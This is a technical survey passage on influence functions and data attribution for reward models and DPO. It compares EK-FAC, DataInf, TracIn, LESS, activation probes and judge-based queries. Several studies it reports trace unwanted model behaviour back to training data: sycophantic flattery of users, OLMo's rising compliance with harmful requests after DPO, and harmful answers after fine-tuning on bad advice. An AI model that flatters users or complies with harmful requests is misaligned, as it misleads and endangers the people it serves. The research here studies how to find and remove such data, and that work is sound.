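*Patterning in Practice* (2026) avoids inverting the curvature matrix. It takes a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the public Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset and samples many nearby weight settings, with lower-loss settings more probable. From these samples it estimates how up-weighting each training pair would change the expected loss on each part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models.

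Giving a training pair more weight makes parameter settings with a high loss on that pair less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high loss on the query, the expected query loss falls. The rate of change is therefore proportional to minus the covariance between the two losses. When the parameters vary little and the training loss is close to quadratic, this covariance reduces to the classical influence formula. Estimating it by sampling requires no second derivatives or assumptions about layers or tokens, but every pair's loss must be computed at many parameter settings.

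### Which libraries accept preference pairs

No library examined here comes with a worked example of EK-FAC on preference pairs, but several could support one.

Kronfluence, a package for K-FAC and EK-FAC, requires the user to define a task for the model. Its introduction, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Kronfluence* (2024), gives an example for handwritten digits and lists linear and two-dimensional convolutional layers as supported. A task with a pairwise loss should fit this design, but the user would also have to handle label sampling. According to the documentation of another library, *simple influence*, the loss function has to sample targets from the model's output to estimate the true Fisher information.

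The curvlinops library is a more convenient starting point because its K-FAC code accepts binary cross-entropy, according to *Internals*. The Bradley-Terry loss is binary cross-entropy with the margin as the model's output and a target of 1. A small wrapper that runs both responses and returns the margin would supply the right loss, but the code would still need to combine the two responses correctly inside each layer.

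*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that supports K-FAC, EK-FAC and LoRA, as well as a reinforcement learning loss that uses a reward for each response. The library's documentation lists settings for prompt, completion and reward columns and for the loss function, but none for chosen and rejected responses, so a user would probably have to add the pairwise loss. The paper also mentions dattri, an older library that implements EK-FAC, DataInf and conjugate gradients, with benchmarks on models up to the size of GPT-2.

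dattri-LLM, a related library for larger models, collects gradients from training code that the user already has. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DATTRI-LLM*, demonstrate this with TRL's trainer for a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Because the library attaches to any backward pass, it should also work with TRL's trainers for DPO and reward models.

The dattri-LLM library records a preference pair differently depending on how the trainer runs the two responses. If the trainer calls the model once for each response, the library tracks the calls as separate "virtual layers". If both responses are rows in one batch, it may store them as separate examples. Either way, the user has to add the two gradients together before scoring. The dot product between two pairs' margin gradients includes products of one pair's chosen-response gradient with the other's rejected-response gradient.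 These products carry a minus sign, and scoring the responses separately would lose them.

A pair with identical chosen and rejected responses, run with dropout switched off, can test any of these libraries. The margin is zero for every setting of the weights, so the pair's gradient, influence score and contribution to the curvature should all be zero. If any is nonzero, the library is treating the two responses as separate examples.

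The speed of EK-FAC differs widely between libraries. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four H200 GPUs, Liu and colleagues measured 84 sequences per second with dattri-LLM and 0.5 with Bergson, while Kronfluence ran out of memory. Much of the gap comes from a further approximation in dattri-LLM, which projected each layer's inputs and output gradients down to 64 dimensions, while the other two libraries used full-size factors. The test used ordinary text with a next-token loss rather than preference pairs, each of which would count as two sequences.

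### Assumptions, storage and cost

| Method | Curvature and assumptions | What it stores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Gauss-Newton matrix if labels are sampled; no curvature between layers or between eigenvectors; eigenvectors that leave out cross-terms between the responses | Two sets of eigenvectors per weight matrix and one eigenvalue per weight | Passes over the training data to fit the factors, then one gradient per training pair |
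| DataInf | Actual-label gradients in published use; no curvature between layers; average of inverses in place of the inverse of the average | Little if it computes gradients twice; otherwise 15.6 TB for 100,000 pairs with 42 million parameters | Two gradients per training pair; 28.8 hours for 100,000 pairs |
| DataInf with OPORP | As for DataInf, plus random error in every dot product | 24.4 GB for 100,000 pairs | One gradient per training pair; 11.1 hours, then 92 seconds |
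| Conjugate gradients | Full Hessian or Gauss-Newton matrix; positive damped curvature; the same matrix at every step | A few vectors as long as the list of trained parameters | Up to thousands of curvature products per query, then one gradient per training pair |

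## What is lost when scores use only gradient similarity?

Gradient similarity leaves the curvature matrix out altogether. Replacing $H^{-1}$ in the influence formula with the identity matrix gives

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{dot}}(k) = -\nabla Q^\top \nabla \ell_k,$$

which is the simplification that Zhang and colleagues use for DPO pairs. It needs one gradient per pair and one for the query.

The dot product estimates the effect of one more training step on a pair. A gradient descent step on pair $k$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell_k$, which changes the query by $\eta\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{dot}}(k)$ to first order. The full formula instead estimates the effect after training has converged again, including how the losses on the other pairs counteract the change.

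In the earlier two-feature example (length and quality), leaving out the matrix changes the scores only slightly. The dot-product scores of pairs A, B and C are +0.54, −0.36 and +1.25, compared with +0.63, −0.39 and +1.41 from the exact inverse.

Ignoring the inverse Hessian can change a score's sign when curvature differs greatly between directions. Suppose the curvature is 1 along a "length" direction, which many pairs share, and 0.001 along a "refusal" direction, which few pairs touch. With a damping of 0.01, the inverse Hessian multiplies gradients by 0.99 along the first and by 91 along the second. Let the query gradient be (1, 1) and a pair's gradient be (2, −1). Their dot product is 1, so the pair appears to help. With the curvature included, the product is $0.99 \times 2 - 91 \approx -89$, so the pair hurts. The same error occurred with Koh and Liang's images of 7s, which all seemed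 helpful without the inverse Hessian.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which measures influence over the training run rather than at its end point. An example's score is the total fall in the query loss over the steps that used it. In the ideal version, where each step uses one example, the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the query loss during training. Classical influence scores add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss, because the training gradients sum to zero there.

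Replaying every step is impractical, so TracIn uses saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(k) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla Q(\theta_c)^\top \nabla \ell_k(\theta_c),$$

where $\theta_c$ are the parameters at checkpoint $c$ and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate before it. Positive scores mark helpful examples here. The sum treats each example as if training visited it once between checkpoints. In a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate for a single step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss.

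Summing over checkpoints matters for preference pairs because the factor that scales each pair's gradient changes as the model learns. Suppose a carelessly labeled pair has a margin of −1 at the first checkpoint, 1 at the second and 4 at the last, when the model has memorized it. Its gradient factors are 0.731, 0.269 and 0.018. A score computed from the final model alone would give this pair almost no weight, while TracIn still includes its early effect. Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, since gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened.

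"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tests TracIn on an image classifier after changing 10% of the training labels to wrong ones. Ranking examples by their influence on their own loss put more than 80% of the wrong labels in the top fifth of the list. Influence functions put fewer than 50% there, although both methods used only the network's last layer. This is good evidence that TracIn can find labeling mistakes, but weaker evidence that gradient similarity can measure one example's influence on another. Without a curvature matrix, an example's influence on itself is its squared gradient length, so the test never compares an example with a separate query. For a preference pair, this gradient length is large when the model is wrong about the pair and also when the two responses are very different.

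TracIn and influence functions also treat duplicates differently. If a dataset contains a hundred near-copies of a biased comparison, each copy has almost no leave-one-out effect, but TracIn gives all hundred a high score. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the copies are influential together. That is useful if the developer plans to delete all of them, but the scores are a poor guide to the effect of deleting just one.

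### LESS

TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for every parameter. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to Adam in order to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. Their pool contained about 270,000 examples, and the query was a handful of examples of the target task. The method has four steps:

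1. Fine-tune LoRA matrices on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each.
2. At every checkpoint, compute each example's gradient and convert it into the step Adam would take.
3. Multiply the result by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which shrinks it to 8,192 numbers. Do the same to the query gradients, without the Adam conversion.
4. Take the cosine between the example's vector and the average query gradient, and add up the cosines over the checkpoints.

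The score is

$$\text{LESS}(k) = \sum_c \eta_c \cos\!\big(\nabla Q(\theta_c),\, \Gamma_k(\theta_c)\big), \qquad \Gamma_k \propto \frac{\rho\,\mu + (1-\rho)\,\nabla\ell_k}{\sqrt{\nu}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is Adam's running average of past gradients, $\nu$ is its running average of squared gradients, and $\rho$ is usually 0.9. The division is done separately for each parameter and gives smaller steps to those with large past gradients, so Adam's scaling works a little like a diagonal curvature matrix. It can't correct for directions that combine many parameters, and the square root makes its correction weaker than that of a true inverse.

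Xia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the selected 5% and averaged its scores on three benchmarks of knowledge, multilingual question answering and reasoning:

| How the 5% was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| LESS | 49.3 |
| LESS with one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Plain gradients from the base model, with no warmup training | 46.2 |
| LESS with dot products instead of cosines | 45.7 |

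Without cosine similarity, LESS did no better than random selection. Adam's scaling mattered less. In a separate comparison with warmup training on the whole pool, LESS scored 50.5 with the scaling and 49.7 with plain gradients. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) found that LESS selected noticeably different examples when the warmup set came from one part of the pool instead of being drawn at random.

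### What normalization does to long responses and large errors

Cosine similarity was so important in LESS because gradient norms depend on response length. The supervised loss averages over tokens, and the token gradients partly cancel, so longer responses have smaller gradients. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that the norm fell roughly as $1/\log T$ for responses of $T$ tokens. Dot products therefore favored short examples. Responses in the pool averaged about 105 tokens, but those selected by dot product averaged 11 to 20. With cosine similarity, the averages ranged from 15 to 101, depending on the benchmark.

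*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the standard DPO loss sums over tokens instead of averaging. This reverses the bias, favoring pairs with long responses. The cosine removes that advantage, but the longer response in a pair still dominates the gradient's direction. In the earlier example with responses of 300 and 50 tokens, the 300-token response contributes 86% of the squared length of $u$ if the token gradients point in unrelated directions.

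Normalization also discards how wrong the model is about a pair, because dividing the gradient by its length cancels the factor $1-\sigma(m)$. Two pairs with the same $\nabla m$ get the same cosine even if the model ranks one correctly and the other incorrectly, each by 4 points.

In the two-feature example, the cosine scores are +0.89 for A, −0.80 for B and +1.00 for C. Pair C's dot-product score was more than twice A's because the model had not yet learned C, but their cosine scores are nearly tied.

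There is a case for discarding gradient magnitude. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes cosine scores as a remedy for dot products that overestimate the influence of outliers with huge gradients. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from their lists before reading them, because those examples ranked as strongly helpful or harmful for many different queries. But a large error is also a useful sign of a careless label. A developer who plans to swap labels rather than delete pairs loses less by using cosine scores, since the effect of relabeling depends on $\nabla m$ without the factor $1-\sigma(m)$.

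LESS itself partly retains the factor, because it adds the running average $\mu$ before normalizing. Suppose the shared part of $\Gamma_k$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the query gradient, while the pair's own part points in the same direction as the query gradient. If the pair's part also has length 1, the cosine is 0.71. If its length is only 0.1, because the model already fits the pair, the cosine is 0.10. The scores of pairs with small gradients therefore all approach the same value.

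### A direct comparison on a reward model

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared dot products with conjugate-gradient influence scores by pruning a preference dataset and retraining. They used OpenAI's TL;DR dataset, in which people compare two summaries of the same post. To save compute, they kept only about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and removed the posts. The Llama-3.2-1B reward model therefore scored summaries without access to the original posts, so pruning could not improve its ability to detect factual mistakes.

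Every training pair was scored against 100 validation pairs and ranked by score. A fraction was then removed from one end of the ranking, and the model was retrained from its original checkpoint with the same settings. Random removal was included for comparison, and the test set had 1,000 pairs.

Gradient similarity did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence scores raised accuracy by 1.5 points over training on everything, the best result at any pruning level. This gain was not statistically significant, since the 95% margin of error is about three points with 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy between 50% and 70%. Influence-based pruning still beat the other pruning methods at the 10% level, and it roughly matched full training with 15% less data.

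The order reversed for helpful pairs. Removing the 30% that gradient similarity rated most helpful reduced the model to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. Test-set noise is less likely to explain a six-point gap, so this is the firmer of the two results.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also compared the two rankings and found that the rankings agreed strongly on the worst pairs but barely more than chance on the best. This is hard to reconcile with the retraining results. If both methods rank mostly the same pairs as most harmful, removing either set should produce similar models. If the two lists of 850 pairs shared 600, for example, the whole difference in accuracy would have to come from the other 250 pairs in each list, or 3% of the data. The difference is at least as likely to be noise.

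Their explanation is that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves steeply, so the curvature matrix matters for them, while helpful pairs lie in flat regions where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity. If so, the two rankings should agree about helpful pairs and disagree about harmful ones, which is the opposite of what they found.

Redundancy may better explain the result for helpful pairs. Suppose the preferred summary is the more specific one in 2,000 pairs. Deleting one pair would hardly change the model, so an accurate influence score for each is small. Gradient similarity rates all 2,000 highly, and deleting them together would stop the model from learning the preference. An experiment that removes 30% of the data at once measures the effect of a group, which favors the dot product. The influence scores were also at a disadvantage because the conjugate-gradient procedure drew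 a new batch of 20 pairs at every step, which made their curvature estimate noisy. The experiment therefore compares scores that ignore curvature with scores that estimate it poorly, on one small dataset.

A larger comparison, on supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, found only a small difference between EK-FAC and gradient cosines. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on bad advice, which made it also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 20% of examples and retrained with 12 combinations of seed and data order. For career advice, removing the most influential examples lowered the rate of harmful answers from about 45% to 40%, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55%. Across three datasets, EK-FAC separated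 the two groups only slightly better than cosines did. Paulo and colleagues used cosines for most of their other models because cosines were much faster to compute.

### Gradients against activations on a real DPO dataset

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire, 2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri tested gradient similarity on a problem that arose unintentionally during training. The open model OLMo 2 7B became more likely to comply with some harmful requests during DPO, but only when the request included a formatting or style instruction. The supervised model from just before DPO refused the same requests. The task was to find which of about 378,000 preference pairs were responsible.

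The adapted version of LESS replaced the supervised loss with the DPO loss. Warmup training ran for four epochs on a random 5% of the pairs. Each pair's gradient covered both responses, and the method kept Adam's scaling and the projection to 8,192 dimensions. The query was 150 pairs with the harmful response marked as chosen and the harmless one as rejected. Pairs whose gradients were similar to the query's were treated as suspect.

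The alternative method was an activation probe, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a behavior. For each of the same 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the supervised model's activations over the tokens of the harmful response, did the same for the refusal, and subtracted. They averaged these differences to get the probe. They then computed the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of that difference with the probe. For a third ranking, they used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one.

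For each ranking, they removed the top pairs, repeated DPO from the supervised model, and measured how often the new model gave harmful responses to 120 prompts from real users. Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%, more than removing the same number using the gradients or the judge. But when they removed the fewest pairs, the gradients and the judge did better. Filtering did not noticeably hurt mathematics or instruction following, though the model refused harmless requests slightly more often.

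Swapping the labels of the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest reduced the behavior by 78% and slightly lowered mathematics performance. The larger effect fits the earlier calculation for relabeling.

Gradient similarity may have done worse on the longer list partly because of the random projection. Projecting nearly perpendicular vectors to 8,192 numbers gives a typical error of 0.011 in their cosine. That error alone would lift 8% of irrelevant pairs above a cosine of about 0.015 at a single checkpoint. Responsible pairs with very high cosines would still rank at the top, but those with low cosines could be hard to tell apart from irrelevant pairs. Xiao and Aranguri did not test this explanation. One way to test it would be to repeat the ranking with larger projections.

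### A probe is a gradient in disguise

The probe and the gradient method are more alike than they look. Imagine a reward model that scores a response as $w^\top h(y)$, where $h(y)$ is the response's average activation and only the weights $w$ are trainable. Its margin gradient is

$$\nabla_w m = h(y^+) - h(y^-),$$

which is exactly the difference that Xiao and Aranguri compute for each pair. Their ranking is therefore cosine gradient similarity for a linear reward model built on a single layer. It ignores everything a pair could change elsewhere in the network, but it also leaves out the noise from more than a hundred million LoRA gradients. *Concept Influence* (2026) derives a related result, in which simple probes are first-order approximations to the influence of training data on a concept.

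Probes are also cheap because they need no backward pass. Scoring the full dataset on an H100 processor took about 12 hours (roughly $30) with the probe and 128 hours (roughly $320) with the gradients. The judge cost $500. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, which involved sampling responses to 8,000 candidates, but the gradient method used the same prompts for its query.

Gradients can be cheaper too. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, use only the gradient of the output layer, which follows directly from a forward pass. For DPO it would be

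$$\beta\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\Big[\sum_{t \in y^+}(p_t - e_t)h_t^\top - \sum_{t \in y^-}(p_t - e_t)h_t^\top\Big],$$

where $p_t$ is the vector of predicted token probabilities, $e_t$ has a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the final hidden state. In supervised fine-tuning, this shortcut cut the computation for the gradient features by a factor of 9.7, and the resulting models scored within 1.3 points of LESS on average. The two methods ranked individual examples differently, though, which matters to a developer who wants to reread particular pairs. LESSER has no DPO experiment.

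Adding curvature back does not necessarily close the gap with probes. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained. The rate fell to 13.9% with random removal, 12.2% with EK-FAC, 2.7% with a probe and zero with a language-model judge. The setting suited the judge, since bad financial advice is easy to recognize from the text. EK-FAC approximates the curvature and still did worse than the probe, which suggests that the missing curvature matrix is not the only reason gradients do worse than activations.

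Activation differences have also worked on newer preference data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used them to predict, before any training, how DPO would change the values that Olmo 3 expresses. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. According to Ai2 (2026), which develops Olmo, Goodfire has since traced a similar rise in harmful compliance in Olmo 3 to individual preference pairs.

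This evidence may overstate how well filtering works in general. Rosser and Lee tested filtering on seven ordinary behaviors that a model learned in supervised fine-tuning, such as using bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples rarely beat random removal, whether EK-FAC, a probe or a judge ranked them. Refusal was the exception. The behavior that Xiao and Aranguri reduced by 63% was a failure to refuse, so their result may not carry over to behaviors that are spread more thinly across the data.

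## What should the influence be measured on?

An influence score applies only to the query it was computed for, and even rewording that query can change the result. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) prepared five versions of the same validation examples that differed only in wording or formatting. They then used LESS to select the top 5% of an instruction-tuning dataset for each version. With Llama-2-7B as the model and HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, as the query, two selections typically shared only about 37% of their examples. The overlap averaged about 65% across five benchmarks.

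Gu and colleagues made influence scores less sensitive to the query's wording by taking gradients from a single middle layer, where rewording changed them less, and by combining the scores with a measure of text similarity. Averaging the query gradient over several wordings should also help. Gu and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how sensitive queries on preference pairs are to wording.

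### Loss on held-out pairs

The simplest query is the average loss on $V$ validation pairs:

$$Q_{\text{loss}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{q=1}^{V} \log \sigma(m_q).$$

The meaning of an influence estimate depends on who labeled the validation pairs. If the developer holds out a random tenth of the dataset, the validation labels have the same biases as the training labels. Pairs that reinforce a preference for length would then lower the query loss and look helpful. This is why Min and colleagues call a purpose-built validation set crucial.

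The loss also gives little weight to validation pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

### The reward for a longer version of the same answer

A developer who is worried about length can measure it directly, as the average reward gap between a long and a short version of the same answer:

$$Q_{\text{len}} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{q=1}^{V}\big[r_\theta(x_q, y_q^{\text{long}}) - r_\theta(x_q, y_q^{\text{short}})\big], \qquad \mathcal{I}(k) = \big(1-\sigma(m_k)\big)\,\nabla Q_{\text{len}}^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m_k.$$

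A positive score means that more weight on pair $k$ raises the reward for length. The scores are in reward points, and every query pair counts equally.

The two-feature example shows how much the choice matters. Adding one unit of length without changing quality gives a query gradient of (1, 0). With the same parameters, curvature and damping as before, the scores are:

| Pair | Loss on the trusted pair | Reward gap for length |
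|---|---|---|
| A (longer, equally good response chosen) | +0.63 | +0.96 |
| B (shorter, better response chosen) | −0.39 | +0.13 |
| C (longer, worse response chosen) | +1.41 | +1.16 |

Pair B's influence changes sign depending on the measurement. Extra weight on B slightly increases the reward for length, even though B's chosen response is shorter. It mainly makes the model reward quality more, which makes pair C harder to fit because C's chosen response is worse, and the model compensates by rewarding length. Extra weight on B still lowers the loss on the trusted pair, whose preferred response was both better and shorter. Whether B is harmful therefore depends on whether the developer cares about padding alone or about long answers that are also worse.

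The reward gap also grows when a training pair makes the model more confident in general, because this increases all of the model's reward differences. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the rewards on a fixed set of responses corrects for this.

It is also hard to write two versions of an answer that differ only in length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that language models change other things when they rewrite a response, such as correcting typos. Their solution is to rewrite twice. Applied to length, a language model would shorten a long answer $y$ and then lengthen the result, and the developer would compare the two rewrites:

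$$r_\theta\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{short}), \text{long})\big) - r_\theta\big(x, \text{Re}(y, \text{short})\big).$$

The typos are now corrected in both texts, so the effect of correcting them cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward independently of the attribute under study.

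The first condition is doubtful for length, because a rewriter has to add material to make an answer longer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test reward models for five biases, including length and flattery. In their example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels. A reward model that prefers the long answer may be rewarding the added detail, in which case influence scores on this query would partly identify training pairs that teach the model to value detail.

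The reward gap between two versions of a response should not always be zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. An influence query about list formatting would therefore mark many training pairs as suspect for teaching a preference that most people share.

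### A flattering reply against a neutral one

For a reward model, a flattery query can use the same kind of reward gap. For a chat model trained with DPO, the natural counterpart is a difference in log-probabilities:

$$Q_{\text{flat}} = \log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{flat}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{neutral}} \mid x).$$

Its gradient is $g^{\text{flat}} - g^{\text{neutral}}$, so the score of training pair $k$ is

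$$\mathcal{I}(k) = \beta\big(1-\sigma(m_k)\big)\,\big(g^{\text{flat}} - g^{\text{neutral}}\big)^\top H^{-1} u_k.$$

With a fixed reference policy, subtracting its log-probabilities from the query would not change the scores.

This query compares two particular replies, so it doesn't measure how often the model flatters people. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the flattering reply from −40 to −50 and that of the neutral reply from −42 to −60. The query rises from 2 to 10, even though the flattering reply has become about 22,000 times less likely. Flattering replies are also usually longer than neutral ones, so the scores would partly measure a preference for length.

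Questions with one-word answers avoid both problems. If a user states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees, the query can be the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". But a training pair may teach the model to answer "Yes" to everything, so the developer should word half the questions to make "No" the answer that agrees with the user.

### A direction in the model's activations

*Concept Influence* replaces the text of a reply with a concept. The query is the model's activation at layer $\ell$ along a fixed direction $v$, such as one that a probe has found for flattery:

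$$Q_v = v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta), \qquad \nabla Q_v = J_\ell^\top v,$$

where $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

The concept query is meant to ignore incidental content. In one test, a model's violent advice about revenge also mentioned identity verification and privacy. Ordinary influence functions connected this reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept query connected it to data about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, which fit the model's "evil" persona much better.

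In the main experiments, models were fine-tuned on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, then retrained without the top-ranked examples. With Qwen2.5-7B, concept queries reduced flattery more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. A simpler method reduced it even more on two of them. This method compares each training response with the model's own answer to the same prompt, along the direction $v$, and took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for the concept query.

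These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the formula also permits using the gradient of the pairwise loss for preference pairs. A more basic limitation is that $Q_v$ depends only on the weights up to layer $\ell$, so it misses any change a training pair makes to how later layers act on the concept. A reward model could also represent flattery clearly without rewarding it, so the reward gap is the better query for reward models.

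### Replies scored by a judge

The most direct query is how often the trained model misbehaves when it writes its own replies. Let $s(x,y)$ be the score that a judge, usually another language model, gives a reply for flattery. The query is the average score over replies sampled from the model:

$$Q_{\text{judge}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big].$$

One cannot differentiate through a judge's verdict, but this is unnecessary, because the parameters affect the average only through the probabilities of the replies. With $K$ sampled replies, the usual policy-gradient estimate is

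$$\nabla Q_{\text{judge}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(s_j - \bar{s}\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score for that prompt. If four replies score 8, 6, 2 and 0, their weights are 4, 2, −2 and −4. Subtracting the average largely removes what the replies have in common, such as being in English. Quirke and colleagues built this type of query into the Bergson library, using a GRPO loss.

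Paulo and colleagues used it to study the models they had trained on bad advice. They sampled ten replies to each of 44 questions and had another model score them from 0 to 9. A query built from half the questions worked about as well as one built from all of them, so the scores did not depend heavily on particular questions.

A judge query misses a behavior on prompts where it is most entrenched. If all ten replies to a prompt flatter the user equally, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. A developer could instead use replies from before and after training, or write contrasting replies, as Xiao and Aranguri did for harmful requests.

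### Before-and-after queries for five measures

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues trained three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Besides the supervised fine-tuning and DPO described earlier, they separately trained each supervised model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. They tested the models at each stage on five measures of trustworthiness.

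| Measure | Test | Average change from start to finish | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations for each of about 1,200 prompts | Too small to distinguish from noise | None clear |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 biased statements the model agrees with | Up 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ethics | Share of 983 immoral acts the model fails to call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | Both stages |
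| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals private details it was told to protect | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |

Only ethics clearly improved. Li and colleagues suggest that agreement with stereotypes rose because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which training on helpfulness data may reinforce.

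They did not test this explanation, and a simpler possibility is that the models became more likely to answer "Yes" to anything. "Yes" is always the bad answer on the stereotype test, which asks whether the model agrees with a biased statement, and always the right answer on the ethics test, which asks whether an act is morally wrong. A general shift toward "Yes" would therefore make a model worse on stereotypes and better on ethics, as happened here. Adding unbiased statements and harmless acts to the tests would help separate the two explanations. Until then, influence scores on either test may identify data that just makes the model more likely to say "Yes".

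For the influence scores, Li and colleagues used DataInf with the matching loss for each stage. Each query pair consisted of the model's outputs from before and after the stage. They then combined the scores $\mathcal{I}(i)$ of all $n$ training examples into one contribution score for each stage and measure:

$$\bar{\mathcal{I}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathcal{I}(i)}{\max_j |\mathcal{I}(j)|}.$$

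In the paper, a high contribution score means that the data pushed the model toward the observed change. With the minus sign, this interpretation requires the later output to be the chosen response in each query pair. The paper's definition makes the earlier output the chosen response, which would reverse the score's meaning, so anyone who reuses the method should check the order.

The average also poorly reflects how much the data contributed. Influence scores, including DataInf's, add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss, so the contribution score there would be zero for every measure, however much training had changed the model. A nonzero value means that the scored model was not at a minimum, either because training stopped early or because the conversion to rank-4 LoRA matrices altered the weights. It describes where further training on the same data would push the model. Dividing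 by the largest score also allows a single outlier to shrink the contribution score.

Li and colleagues report that the contribution scores agree with the benchmark results. This is partly true for the two largest models. In those models, the stereotype scores were 0.064 and 0.115 for supervised fine-tuning but no higher than 0.045 for PPO or DPO, and the privacy scores were higher for PPO and DPO than for supervised fine-tuning. The pattern is less consistent for the smaller models. In Pythia-2.8B, PPO had the highest stereotype score, although supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in behavior.

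The paper's other check was whether the scores matched intuition on training pairs picked because they looked harmful. In one pair, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen response says that some stereotypes are "well-founded". The scores mostly had the expected sign, but the paper shows only five such pairs and no random pairs for comparison. When the average score is positive, many ordinary pairs will also have positive scores. A stronger test would mix the highest-scoring pairs with random ones and have people rate them without seeing the scores, or remove the highest-scoring pairs and retrain.

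### From the reward model to the chat model

Li and colleagues computed the PPO scores on the reward model that guided PPO, not on the chat models, because they could not apply the influence formula directly to a model trained by reinforcement learning. The scores estimate how training pairs affect the reward for a chat model's outputs, but not how PPO then uses that reward.

In an ideal case, one can calculate the missing step. Suppose reinforcement learning finds the best possible policy for a reward $r$ with penalty $\beta$, the same optimum from which DPO starts. Then

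$$\log\frac{\pi(y^{\text{flat}} \mid x)}{\pi(y^{\text{neutral}} \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\text{flat}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\text{neutral}} \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\big[r(x,y^{\text{flat}}) - r(x,y^{\text{neutral}})\big].$$

A change in the reward gap therefore changes the log-odds of the flattering reply by $1/\beta$ times as much. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a group of training pairs that adds 0.1 to the gap would add 2 to the log-odds. If the chat model had to choose between only these two replies and started with a 10% chance of flattering, the chance would rise to 45%. Starting from 0.01%, it would rise only to 0.07%. So the same influence on the reward model can have a large or negligible effect on the chat model, depending on how likely the chat model already was to flatter.

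The same calculation suggests a better query for the reward model. Let $f(y)$ be a judge's flattery score for a reply. At the optimum, giving a training pair a little extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the chat model's average flattery at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_\pi\!\Big(f(y),\, \frac{dr(x,y)}{d\epsilon}\Big).$$

A developer can sample replies from the finished chat model, have a judge score them for flattery, and use the covariance between flattery and reward as the query. Replies that the chat model never writes don't affect this covariance, and neither do changes that raise every reward equally.

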